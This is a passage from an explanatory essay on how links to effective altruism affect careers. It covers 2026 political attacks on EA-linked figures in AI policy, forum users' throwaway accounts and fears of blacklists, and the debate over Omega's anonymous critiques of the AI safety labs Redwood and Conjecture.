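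The same speech had not kept Matheny out of government before. It had been public for years when he held several posts in the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022. The outcome changed because power passed to people with different views on AI regulation.

A similar-looking case in April 2026 had a different cause. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct its centre for testing AI models, then replaced him within days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, but the department gave no such reason. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)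 says the director was "hired and then fired".

None of these accounts mentions effective altruism or anything Burns had written. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If the reported reason is correct, Burns lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which he could hardly have hidden.

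Attacks on effective altruism itself grew much louder in September 2026, when Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

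A memo then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, say in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that one of Trump's political advisers outside the government wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Part of the case against Daniela was her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and works at Anthropic.

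These campaigns have mostly targeted chief executives, senior officials and companies, so they don't show how a junior applicant with a few forum posts would fare. An agency that rejects such an applicant has no reason to announce why, so unreported cases could be common or rare. The risk is probably highest for political appointments, where officials look for loyalty to the president's agenda, and for jobs that attract press coverage.

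### A fraud and a fight over regulation

FTX and the 2026 campaign have both hurt the movement's reputation, but for largely different reasons. FTX raised doubts about honesty and judgment. The movement's most celebrated donor had stolen from his customers, and people asked why its leaders had trusted him. Those doubts applied to all of effective altruism, including its work on malaria and farm animals.

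Trump's officials object to effective altruism on policy grounds, saying that the AI safety views associated with it would put the United States behind China. Trump himself has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to legislation. It also points out that the movement is a convenient target for a Republican administration, since about 70% of its members lean left.

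The timing supports this explanation. The attacks peaked almost four years after FTX collapsed, within days of the executives' calls for a slowdown. If disgust at the fraud were the main cause, they should have peaked in late 2022 or around Bankman-Fried's trial a year later. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic opinion piece hostile to both sides, says the movement had briefly faded from view after FTX until the Defense Department's post started the new conflict.

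But opponents can still use the scandal against effective altruists. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, cited Bankman-Fried as a warning that effective altruists' talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. Sankar was arguing against people who want to slow AI down. The White House memo also mentions Bankman-Fried, but doesn't connect him to its other complaints.

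One of the two problems may also outlast the other. The share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell from 19% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, so fewer interviewers are likely to ask about it each year. Hostility to AI regulation depends on who is in office and how much AI is in the news, so an election could weaken it quickly or make it worse. It comes from both parties. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

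There were small signs of a partisan divide before the campaign. When Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans responded positively. Support had also fallen more among Republicans than among Democrats since the previous survey. The interviews ended in April 2025, so they don't measure how the attacks of 2026 affected public opinion. Millions of people may have first heard of effective altruism from someone attacking it.

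People can reject effective altruism and still share its worries about AI. In a Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A researcher could express that view to most audiences without much trouble, but mentioning effective altruism could alienate some of them.

### Old posts as proof

Forum writing makes affiliation unusually easy to prove. A post under a real name shows the author, date and site, and a search engine can find it years later. Deleting the original may not remove every version, because other websites carry copies. GreaterWrong, for instance, displays posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum.

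People looking for evidence of someone's affiliation can cite a forum account without reading the posts. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement, claims in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* to expose a planned effort behind the calls to slow AI. Its evidence against one non-profit leader includes his having had an EA Forum account since 2015 and having spoken at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. It treats the Forecasting Research Institute's forum account as another link.

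A forum account is poor evidence of coordination. People open accounts to ask a question or to disagree with somebody, and research organisations post wherever readers might be interested. Some of effective altruism's harshest critics have accounts on its forum. But a hurried official checking a list of names may not look further, and the account holder may never learn that anyone checked.

People can also read the same public statement differently years later. Matheny's advice to look for government jobs was ordinary career guidance for his audience in 2017, but eight years later Fox News's source used it as evidence of infiltration. People posting today can't know which of their opinions will become politically awkward by 2034, so some use throwaway accounts when they expect journalists to be reading.

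Posts on LessWrong carry a similar risk, though the evidence for it is thinner. These surveys had no questions about the rationalist community, and officials have attacked effective altruism by name. AFP calls rationalism a neighbouring movement that shares many members and ideas with effective altruism. An outsider who knows about this overlap may not care which of the two forums an applicant used.

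### Keeping a distance

Anthropic's leaders have responded by denying that they belong to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps shape the character of Anthropic's AI model, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member.

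Readers may doubt these statements even if they are true, because the movement has no formal membership and the ties are easy to find. Scribner notes that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist, but also that Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. AFP reports Dario Amodei's denial, then adds that Karnofsky, now his brother-in-law, was once his roommate. Despite the denials, both of them appeared in the White House memo, whose author judged them by their connections.

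Less prominent people do something similar. In the discussion about CVs, one user said they knew several effective altruists who played down their involvement because they feared for their careers, often while considering government work. The user thought this was probably a mistake, partly because outsiders who knew the movement tended to like it, and agreed with Toby Ord, one of its founders, who had called for more earnestness and sincerity. There is no count of how many people have removed the movement from their profiles.

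Being open about an affiliation also has a practical advantage. An employer who sees a university society on a CV learns a minor fact about the applicant, but one who finds out later from a hostile article may wonder why the applicant left it out and what else is missing. Because the record is public, hiding an affiliation works only if nobody looks, and the employers who care most about affiliation are the most likely to look.

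An applicant for an accounting job can leave a forum profile off a one-page CV without lying, just as they might leave off a chess club. But if an official form or an interviewer asks about affiliations directly, a false answer can lose them a job that the affiliation alone would not have.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has decided to be more open. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the criticism was an opportunity to explain the movement, because "people are curious to learn about us now". Openness makes sense for an organisation that wants new supporters, but an individual has less to gain, since they take all the risk with their employer while the movement gets most of the benefit. A participant at one of the movement's conferences in New York described effective altruism as based on values and not on identity. This makes it easier to talk about, because an applicant can describe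 choosing charities by evidence without saying that they are an effective altruist.

### One record, several employers

Whether a public link to effective altruism helps or hurts depends mostly on where someone applies. At an AI safety organisation, good forum posts can lead to an invitation or serve as a writing sample. Suppose such posts raise the chance of an interview at a safety organisation from 20% to 30%, make no difference at ordinary companies, and cut the chance from 20% to 5% for politically sensitive government jobs. Someone who applies for ten safety jobs and two government jobs can then expect to gain one interview and lose 0.3. Someone who applies for two safety jobs and ten government jobs can expect to gain 0.2 interviews and lose 1.5.

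The percentages are invented, but the second person's problem is real. AI policy is a large part of AI safety, and many of its most influential jobs are in government. If people who want those jobs stay silent to protect their record, they give safety organisations and grantmakers less evidence of what they can do.

A writer can avoid part of the risk by publishing somewhere less tied to the movement. A technical paper on arXiv or an essay in a policy journal can demonstrate the same skill as a forum post, without a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. But changing venue doesn't help a writer whose views an administration dislikes, since an official who opposes AI regulation will object to an essay in favour of it wherever it appears.

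## Why do critics use throwaway accounts, and are their fears justified?

In early 2023 many people on the EA Forum posted from throwaway accounts, or burners, to keep what they wrote off their public record. Someone who skimmed recent posts and comments for about five minutes found ten anonymous accounts that looked new. FTX had recently collapsed, Time had published an article about sexual harassment and abuse among effective altruists, and some users expected journalists to search the Forum for quotes.

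*The number of burner accounts is too damn high* complained that these accounts were a sign the community was failing at something. Its author didn't think burner users were necessarily irrational, and argued that if they were responding sensibly to their environment, people should fix the environment. But the author also thought that some anonymous comments amounted to "actual cowardice", and that standards of integrity fall when people won't say what they believe and accept the consequences.

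A person who had used a burner in 2021 replied on 8 February with *Why People Use Burner Accounts*. The author still went to the movement's conferences and worked for an organisation that got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. They wrote that the two biggest reasons for using a burner were funding and the possibility that organisations kept blacklists.

An anonymous group called ConcernedEAs also joined the argument. It had recently published *Doing EA Better* (2023), a very long critique of the movement, which explained that the group's members hid their names for the same reasons that kept other people quiet.

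### What they were afraid of

Between them, the people who defended anonymity named four things that a signed criticism might cost:

- Grants, because a few closely connected funders pay for most of the movement's research on catastrophic risks, and such work is hard to fund from anywhere else.
- Jobs, because employers in a small field may remember who criticised them.
- Invitations to events, shared offices and social circles.
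- A good name outside the movement, if a journalist quotes the post or it becomes the first search result for its author.

The fourth reason has little to do with how effective altruists treat their critics, and would remain even if every grantmaker welcomed criticism. One user of a burner account said they were happy to defend the same opinions at their local group, where people would hear them out. They hid their name on the Forum because they feared that a journalist would label them a eugenicist. Several others worked outside the movement in jobs where reputation mattered, and always posted under invented names.

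Some users had reasons for using throwaway accounts that had little to do with fear. One said they usually switched to a throwaway because an argument might get annoying. Another wrote favourable posts anonymously, partly to avoid seeming to show off their loyalty. A third apparently created a new account only to use the username as a subject line.

ConcernedEAs argued that the danger depends on what someone criticises. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the group's longer post, separates shallow critiques from deep ones. Proposing to rate a charity programme 12% higher would be shallow, while arguing that the movement does something fundamental wrong, or criticising a prominent person, would be deep. The group loved how open the movement was to shallow critiques, but thought that anyone known for deep ones would struggle to get funding.

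It inferred this partly from how few funded projects are deep critiques. That is weak evidence by itself, since critics who expect a refusal may never apply, just as few LessWrong writers had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. Nobody outside the funds can see the applications.

### What one question could cost

*Why People Use Burner Accounts* explains why its author, who wanted to question some of Open Philanthropy's grants, feared doing so openly. The author liked to think that Open Philanthropy kept no blacklist, but even a 1% to 20% chance of one was too high, because their employer might lose its funding and they had to make a living.

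Suppose that losing the job would cost the author $100,000 in pay before they found another, and that if a blacklist exists, asking the question is sure to put them on it. The expected cost of signing, in dollars, is then between

$$0.01\times 100{,}000=1{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.20\times 100{,}000=20{,}000.$$

If the author signed, readers might take the question a little more seriously and think better of the author. If that is worth $500 to the author, they should hide their name even at the bottom of the range. A funder who persuaded them that the risk was 1% rather than 20% would cut the expected cost by $19,000, but the author should still stay anonymous.

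Assuming that a blacklist would certainly catch the author is pessimistic. If only one question in ten got the asker blacklisted, the expected cost would fall to between $100 and $2,000. Signing would then make sense if the chance that a blacklist exists were below 5%. That threshold is within the author's range, so a careful person could choose to sign or not.

A public question can be worth asking for the movement even when it isn't for the author. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of stopping a wasteful $1 million grant, it is worth $50,000 on average, more than twice the author's highest expected cost. But the author would bear that whole cost, and the benefit would go to whichever projects got the money instead. If ten people notice the same bad grant and each considers only their own costs and benefits, none of them will ask about it.

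A burner account lets the author ask the question with much less risk, though readers may trust the post less. One burner user said that they would otherwise have posted nothing.

ConcernedEAs had a painful example of the harm silence can do. Before FTX collapsed, someone entered an essay in a contest for criticism of effective altruism and warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the essay won nothing. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave several reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and its author eventually deleted it. One good warning doesn't prove that anonymous warnings are usually right, and people remember this one because FTX later collapsed. Still, effective altruism depended on Bankman-Fried's money, so it had an obvious interest in hearing the warning.

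Several people thought the burner user's calculation left out the rewards of signing criticism. In their experience, effective altruists admire people who criticise in public. A critic who proves right looks prescient, one who proves wrong can win respect by admitting it, and one whom most readers reject may still find allies. If signing were worth $25,000 to the author in reputation, it would be the better choice even at a 20% risk.

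Someone objected that this list omitted the risk that powerful people will decide the critic is a troublemaker and sink their career. Another user said they had benefited a lot over the years from posting controversial opinions under their own name. Someone replied that this user mostly defended the views of the movement's leaders, was close to them, and had an unusually high tolerance for conflict. A junior employee with none of these advantages can't expect the same results.

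In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie Gooen described a similar problem inside companies. An employee gains little by criticising a manager, so even a 3% chance of resentment may be enough to keep them quiet. They might never find out whether the manager resented them. Gooen had done some funding work and knew many funders personally, but they still made him very nervous. He thought upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from senior jobs in the movement, because there are few funders and their opinions seem so similar.

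That similarity makes it much more likely that every funder will hold a criticism against its author. If five funders each have a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is about one in three million if they decide independently, but 5% if they talk to each other and always reach the same view.

### Can a group frighten itself?

Some readers of the original complaint thought the fear might be a mistake that reinforced itself. Someone says that critics get punished, so a few people post anonymously to be safe. Others see the anonymous posts, conclude that punishment must be common, and hide their names too. After a few rounds, hundreds of people may be afraid because of one story that nobody has checked. The user who proposed this could believe that retaliation had happened at some point, but would have been very surprised if it were widespread, especially since many of the anonymous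 posts were so mild.

Another commenter argued that people who hide their identity because they are afraid of funny looks will tend to say they fear for their careers, since that gets sympathy and admitting the real reason seems cowardly. This commenter believed that effective altruist organisations retaliated about as much as other white-collar employers. But in all the cases they knew of, the cause was something more serious than a forum post, such as giving practical support to an organisation that was out of favour.

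Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that people's wish to hide their identities was not strong evidence that they needed to. One reader found this dismissive, while another took him to mean that throwaway accounts might be almost equally common whether or not hiding was necessary.

To see how this works, let $R$ mean that retaliation is common, and suppose an outsider starts by giving it a 20% chance. Let $B$ mean that many burner accounts appear. Burners are free and journalists are reading, so $B$ is likely in any case, with a probability of 90% if retaliation is common and 80% if it is rare. After seeing the burners, the outsider should believe

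$$P(R\mid B)=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.8}\approx 22\%.$$

The estimate has hardly moved. Now let $F$ mean that many users believe retaliation is common, and give that an even chance at the start. If they believe it, burners will again appear with a probability of 90%. If they don't, the probability might be only 20%. The result is

$$P(F\mid B)=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}\approx 82\%.$$

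Many burner accounts can be good evidence that people are afraid without being good evidence that their fear is justified. The figures are invented, and the second result would be weaker if most burner users were avoiding annoying arguments. But the original complaint is still reasonable here, because widespread fear is a problem for a community even when it is mistaken.

Sceptics also asked for examples of people who had suffered for their posts. ConcernedEAs replied that there would be few examples of suppressed work, because frightened people don't publish it. Their answer makes the claim difficult to test, but the logic is partly sound. Suppose victims can rarely prove what happened, so the chance of a well-documented case coming to light is 20% if retaliation is common and 2% if it is rare. An outsider who initially sees a 20% chance that retaliation is common should lower that estimate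 only to about 17% after finding no such case. Finding one would raise it to about 71%, so a single documented case would be much stronger evidence than any number of burner accounts.

### Scores and blacklists

The best-known evidence that an organisation planned to track people's views is a 2019 draft. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were testing a score called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". They intended to score attendees of the movement's conferences, identify those likely to become highly dedicated, and share the list with career advisers at 80,000 Hours. Someone leaked the draft to Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who described it in her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk*. According to the article, applicants who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on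 AI or for effective altruist organisations got the highest.

CEA dropped the proposal to score people at conferences. Nobody in the dispute claimed that CEA had ever scored people's forum posts, or that a low score had cost anyone a job. But a Forum user argued that people who learn of such a plan can reasonably wonder whether someone is also tracking what they write online.

Defenders said that wanting "value-aligned" people need not count against critics. They took the term to mean caring about the same goals, and someone who spends a free evening explaining how an organisation could do better evidently cares. For example, they said Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, could fairly reject an applicant who had written a post arguing that animal suffering doesn't matter. But a post arguing that statistical errors had led the group to overrate the suffering of chickens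 compared with fish should help an applicant, even though it is very critical.

This works only if evaluators use the term that way, and critics alleged that some used it to mean agreement with the usual opinions. A senior member of Rethink Priorities, which ignored forum posts when hiring, had seen something similar. Some senior people in the movement had refused to work with others who didn't seem worried enough about human extinction, without ever asking them about it. He had also heard, though only from the candidate, that an employer had turned someone down for not giving enough weight to the distant future. The employer could have known this only from the candidate's public writing.

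Blacklists are even harder to investigate. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* notes that an organisation with a blacklist will deny having one and may add anyone who asks, and that an organisation without one can't prove its denial is true.

The author had never seen a blacklist. They based their belief on anecdotes and on the vague language that some organisers and funders used to reject people, such as "epistemically weak". They later removed one of the anecdotes on request. A scholarship applicant they knew had received the feedback "not truth-seeking enough". When the author asked people in the rationalist community to explain such a judgment, about half the time they couldn't.

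Much of the disagreement came from different understandings of the word "blacklist". One reader took it to mean a record of people who had committed assault or were dangerous, with a very high bar for inclusion. Another thought of notes about who had once run an event badly. A third assumed that people in any field make private enquiries about applicants all the time. The burner user meant a list that people end up on for trivial reasons, such as having spoken badly of an organiser's friend. A community could easily have the first three and not the last, but a person who stops getting invitations can't tell which of the four is responsible.

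### Critics who used their names

People in this dispute cited Cremer and Luke Kemp more than any other named critics. Their 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", argued that research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) relied too much on one "techno-utopian" set of assumptions and needed more diverse voices. About 20 people reviewed the paper, and it went through 28 versions. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously but signed it because they wanted a community in which nobody had to fear signing such a paper.

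They said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, mostly because they feared it would offend funders and cost the authors' institutions money. Some reviewers accused them of bad intentions. Other people privately thanked them for saying what they wouldn't dare to write themselves, and asked not to be named.

But Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. They had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found the answers unconvincing. Cremer said her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the fears were unjustified. She thought the funder might behave well while researchers lower down did harm by acting as if it wouldn't.

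If she is right, the fear of the funder was mistaken, but criticism could still damage a career. A supervisor who expects a funder to punish criticism may discourage a junior colleague from publishing it, and the colleague's career suffers as a result. The evidence comes from the authors, who have a stake in the story, and some of the reviewers who opposed the paper may have thought it was poor. Still, the authors signed their account, which is rare in this dispute. Critics were still citing it years later, for example in *How democratic is effective altruism really* (2025).

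Anonymous users offered other cases. One wrote that an influential senior person had explicitly refused to support their project because of their opinions. The person didn't say which opinions, but the user concluded that it was their criticism of the movement's leaders, because nobody had ever objected to their other opinions. Readers couldn't check this account, though the user said they would give their name and more details if senior people showed more interest in how often such things happened.

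Admissions by people who weren't complaining of retaliation may be better evidence, because they had no reason to exaggerate the danger. One commenter suspected that people vastly overrate how much anybody cares about forum posts. The only result of their own posts had been that a few people at the movement's conferences recognised them from one about snakebites. But two days earlier the same commenter had lashed out at someone who had made a reasonable point, and didn't blame that person for wanting an anonymous account.

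Another user had been upset by an anonymous post that he read as an attack on unconventional people like him. He admitted that he probably couldn't ignore the post if he ever had to assess its author for a job, and that the author had probably been wise to stay anonymous.

One user, who suspected that ConcernedEAs might not belong in the movement, made a milder admission. Somebody asked whether this user would be less likely to hire the group's members if they had signed their names. "Plausibly, but who knows," the user answered, adding that they had no say in hiring.

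Other critics have done well under their own names. One Forum user guessed that they had benefited overall from criticising eleven organisations, including CEA, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. The critic who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism* told Gooen that it regularly got him invited to speak at effective altruism events. He found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. He also said that he had been frightened at times and couldn't promise that he would never suffer for what he wrote.

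These successes are less reassuring than they look, because people who lost their position after criticising the movement may no longer be around to comment. Another published critic in the same discussion thought that powerful people often wrongly conclude that everyone feels safe to object, because their colleagues, who mostly agree with them, feel safe objecting on small points. He said many people who doubted the movement's focus on the distant future had told him it wouldn't be smart to say so.

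An AI safety researcher who knew people who had suffered for speaking out tried to work out why he never had. He shared most of the leaders' ethical beliefs, made careful claims, learned how an audience thought before criticising it, and kept vaguer complaints for trusted friends. He thought it probably also helped that he was a technically minded white man who wasn't a leftist, and that he had some achievements nobody could ignore. A left-wing user with few of these advantages replied that they hadn't suffered either, though they could imagine some organisations holding their posts against them.

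The fear of organised punishment therefore has little support. There is better evidence that critics suffer smaller losses, such as a mentor withdrawing or a supervisor advising against publishing. Correcting a calculation probably carries almost no risk and may win a prize, but a critic who accuses a major funder of a conflict of interest while depending on its money takes a real risk, which nobody has measured.

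### Promises and proof

Senior people tried to calm these fears. Shlegeris quoted a statement by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, about how he evaluated people by their public statements. Readers took it as an assurance that he wouldn't hold disagreement against them. Shlegeris said he was somewhat more judgmental than Karnofsky, but that Karnofsky's position was not unusual among senior effective altruists.

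A critic dismissed such assurances as cheap talk. A vindictive funder can make one as easily as a tolerant funder can, so it doesn't help an applicant tell them apart. It also binds only the person who makes it. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that his views about arguing in public had changed a lot over time. He has since left for Anthropic, so an applicant today would need to know what his successors think.

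Someone retorted that this critic shouldn't dismiss the promise as empty. GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, had liked the critic's own work enough to give him tens of thousands of dollars and start a contest to get more like it. Money is much more convincing than a promise. But another user pointed out that GiveWell had paid for technical criticism, and that people who question a conflict of interest or an abuse of power can't expect the same welcome. The critic added that the movement had just held a large contest for criticism and people were still using throwaway accounts.

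ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep critiques were safe. They mainly wanted organisations to put people with very different views on the bodies that award grants and choose staff. They also suggested that institutions give known critics a year's funding to write. A sceptic worried that an organisation might then hire a critic whose ideas nobody thought were good, just to look open-minded. The sceptic also doubted that a rejected critic could ever tell retaliation from honest disagreement.

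One user offered to test whether criticizing a real funder would reduce the grant they received from it. The user would write an application for a project they wanted to do, post it on the Forum, and ask several grantmakers how much they would give. The user would then publish the harshest criticism of the funder they could honestly defend, and apply. If the grant was smaller than the estimates, the criticism had probably hurt the application.

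A commenter objected that early estimates might be a poor guide to the final grant even without the criticism. The commenter also pointed out that the user had just described the plan in public under their own name, so any grantmaker surprised by the attack would soon find out that it was an experiment. The user admitted that they should have proposed it from a burner account, and suggested finding an applicant whom the grantmakers wouldn't connect with them.

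## How much weight does criticism carry without a name?

In early 2023, while EA Forum users argued about throwaway accounts, one user with a persistent pseudonym described what readers lose when they don't know who is writing. The user thought readers lose nothing with some claims and a great deal with others.

### What each kind of account puts at stake

An abstract argument loses no weight when its author is anonymous, because readers can check it themselves. For example, an anonymous poster on 4chan solved an open problem in combinatorics during a discussion of anime. Mathematicians accepted the proof and published it with credit to "Anonymous 4chan poster".

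Expertise is harder to claim without a name. If a professional statistician says under their real name that an analysis is nonsense, readers have good reason to listen. They also have good reason to listen to a pseudonymous user with years of sound statistical posts, but someone using a new throwaway account would first have to show some competence.

Reports about people and organisations depend most on who wrote them. Suppose someone writes that an organisation turned them down for a job because they had the wrong friends. If they sign the post, people close to the organisation can find out whether they applied and who their friends are, and a lie will damage their reputation. If they use a pseudonym, nobody can look up the application, and they can't give the date and job title without revealing who they are. Readers who catch a pseudonymous writer in one false story will still doubt the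 next one, but that doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the account only once.

Gwern, the LessWrong essayist, shows how a writer can build a record under a pseudonym. He has used the name for well over a decade, and in a 2020 essay he argued that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger. Readers can compare the essay with what has happened since without knowing his legal name.

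Two people who once worked at Conjecture, the London alignment company, share the pseudonym janus. Their best-known idea is that a large language model simulates whatever kind of writer or character might have produced the text so far. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), Omega's critique of Conjecture, AI safety researchers liked this work more than almost anything else the company produced. But an employer can't tell from a shared name which of the two had the idea. And a record of good work on language models is weak evidence that an author will be fair about a former colleague.

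One person can also open several throwaway accounts and seem to be a crowd. The pseudonymous user pointed to two past cases and guessed that a large share of the recent anonymous accusations came from very few people. Suppose a reader gives an accusation a 10% chance of being true, and an anonymous report is three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. Three reports from separate people should raise the chance to 75%, but three from one person with three accounts should raise it only to 25%.

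### What Omega told its readers

Omega, the anonymous team that had complained about Redwood's unpublished research, faced these problems in 2023. It published its critique of Redwood at the end of March and one of Conjecture in June. In the Redwood post, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega said its members included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, along with others who had spent a lot of time in the Bay Area community. The original version of the Conjecture post listed only one experienced technical researcher and one non-technical person.

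Both descriptions may be accurate. Omega later explained that these two were the main authors and that other people had contributed to some posts. But readers couldn't tell who had made which judgment, or whether a harsh verdict on research came from the technical author. The authors didn't name their employers or funders. They said signing would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

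Omega tried to make up for its anonymity with careful procedure. It estimated that the Redwood critique had taken at least 50 hours to write. The team sent each organisation a draft before publication and publicly logged later changes. For the Conjecture critique, it also asked a small group of experienced alignment researchers for comments, but it didn't name them, so their involvement couldn't reassure a sceptical reader.

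Two corrections to Omega's anonymous critique of Redwood required different kinds of knowledge. Omega had claimed that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood much more than any other non-profit lab, but added an exception after a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million while it was still a non-profit. Anyone with access to a list of grants could have made that correction. Omega had also reported a complaint about unwelcome flirting at Constellation, the office that Redwood ran, but removed it after the person who had supplied the story said it hadn't happened there. That correction had to come from someone who knew about the incident.

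### The fight over Conjecture

The Conjecture critique was much harsher. Omega called most of the company's public research low quality, questioned whether its chief executive could be trusted, and advised people against working there. Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" in a reply that Omega published in full. They said Omega had obscured the details of private conversations in ways that prevented them from answering. They also accused Omega of relying mostly on confidential discussions from August 2022 with the team of FTX's grantmaking fund and about 15 people who helped it choose grants.

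Omega denied this and said that more than 90% of the post came from public information and its own impressions, formed partly in conversation with Conjecture and others in the field. That figure is only partly reassuring, because readers can't check Omega's impressions. The rest of the post also included some of the most serious accusations. Omega said that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to investors and government officials, and that it couldn't give details because its sources had asked for confidentiality.

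One commenter had heard a different story about the investors from current and former staff, who said the chief executive had been very direct about wanting to reduce the risks of AI. This commenter couldn't share all their information either, so two sets of unnamed sources contradicted each other and readers couldn't tell which to believe. Another reader made the same objection to the claim that Conjecture had lost goodwill among British policymakers. The authors, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, which left readers almost no way to judge the claim. The reader added that the authors couldn't draw on any trust they had earned under their own names.

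Other parts of the critique were easy to check. In 2019 Conjecture's future chief executive, then an undergraduate, said he had replicated GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. By his own published figures, his model had a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard test, while OpenAI's smallest version had scored 29.41 and its largest 18.34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. He had already admitted his mistakes in public. Omega's anonymity doesn't make these figures less reliable, but one student project is weak evidence for its further claim that, years later, he still paid too little attention to accuracy.

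The weight of an anonymous judgment of research quality depends on whether the reader can check it. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's research combined wouldn't meet the standard of a workshop paper, a short paper for a small meeting usually attached to a conference. Readers with the right training could look at the research and decide for themselves. Everyone else had to rely on Omega's competence, and they knew little about it beyond one author's years of experience. Some of Omega's members had already accepted that their competence had limits in the case of Buck Shlegeris.

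Commenters also argued about the advice to job-seekers. One thought that a public warning against an employer needed extremely strong evidence, because newcomers might give up on Conjecture after reading it. Another replied that a warning shouldn't need more evidence than a recommendation, because companies already advertise themselves and a criticised company has every reason to point out errors. The first commenter was persuaded, and now objected only to Omega's wording. Omega had meanwhile softened the advice to say that most other AI safety organisations were better places to work, and described the kind of person who might do well at Conjecture.

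In the open discussion, one commenter said they had heard at least half a dozen accounts of working at Conjecture or considering it, none of them positive. A current employee replied that they and all six colleagues they had asked enjoyed working there. Neither account is strong evidence, because people who pass on stories about an employer tend to pass on bad ones, and colleagues may not want to complain to each other. Readers could, however, judge for themselves whether Conjecture's staff were defensive about criticism. One person who had doubted this became less doubtful after reading the company's reply and a response by janus.

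Votes didn't resolve the dispute. At one point the Conjecture critique had 113 karma from 80 votes on the EA Forum and 13 from 66 votes on LessWrong. One user suggested that Conjecture's culture was closer to LessWrong's, while another doubted it. Readers on both sites saw the same text and had no access to Omega's sources, so the gap reflects differences between the two audiences more than the merit of the accusations.

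### A demand for disclosure

A reply on the EA Forum soon called for Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest immediately. The reply argued that people have a right to face their accuser, and that someone acting in bad faith would write much as Omega did. It also asked the AI safety and effective altruism communities to agree on principles for anonymous criticism.

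The person who made this demand had also used a throwaway account. They said they had no ties to the organisations Omega had criticised, but nobody could verify this. A commenter noticed the throwaway account and thought that if people needed one even to criticise Omega, they must be more afraid than the commenter had realised. The poster saw no inconsistency. They accepted that anonymity has its uses, but wanted some way to verify anonymous authors and offered to be verified themselves.

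The demand was reasonable, because readers would want to know whether Omega's authors worked for a competitor or had once failed to get a job at Conjecture. But in a small field, full disclosure can reveal who an author is. Suppose 300 people have more than four years' experience in technical AI safety. If a tenth of them have received money from a particular funder, and a tenth of those once worked at a particular company, an author who discloses both facts is one of three people.

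Omega didn't reveal its authors' affiliations. In July 2023, it published an introduction to the series that explained its methods and repeated that its authors might have something to gain. The introduction said that people in the field mostly criticise organisations in private conversations that newcomers never hear. Omega had argued earlier that organisations already make the positive case for themselves, and that a company with $10 million and more than 20 staff could easily answer a few volunteers.

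The non-technical author also wrote that the days after the Conjecture post had been "pretty tough", and felt accused by some comments of trying to mislead people. The author had spent many weekends writing the critique and several more hours that week answering comments, and suspected that people would have phrased things differently if they had known who they were talking to. Several readers responded kindly, including one who disagreed strongly with both critiques but wanted more people to examine organisations in this way.

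Anonymity protected the authors' careers but not their feelings. They also gave up any credit for the critiques, as Omega told a commenter who had questioned its approach.

### A false claim about a conference

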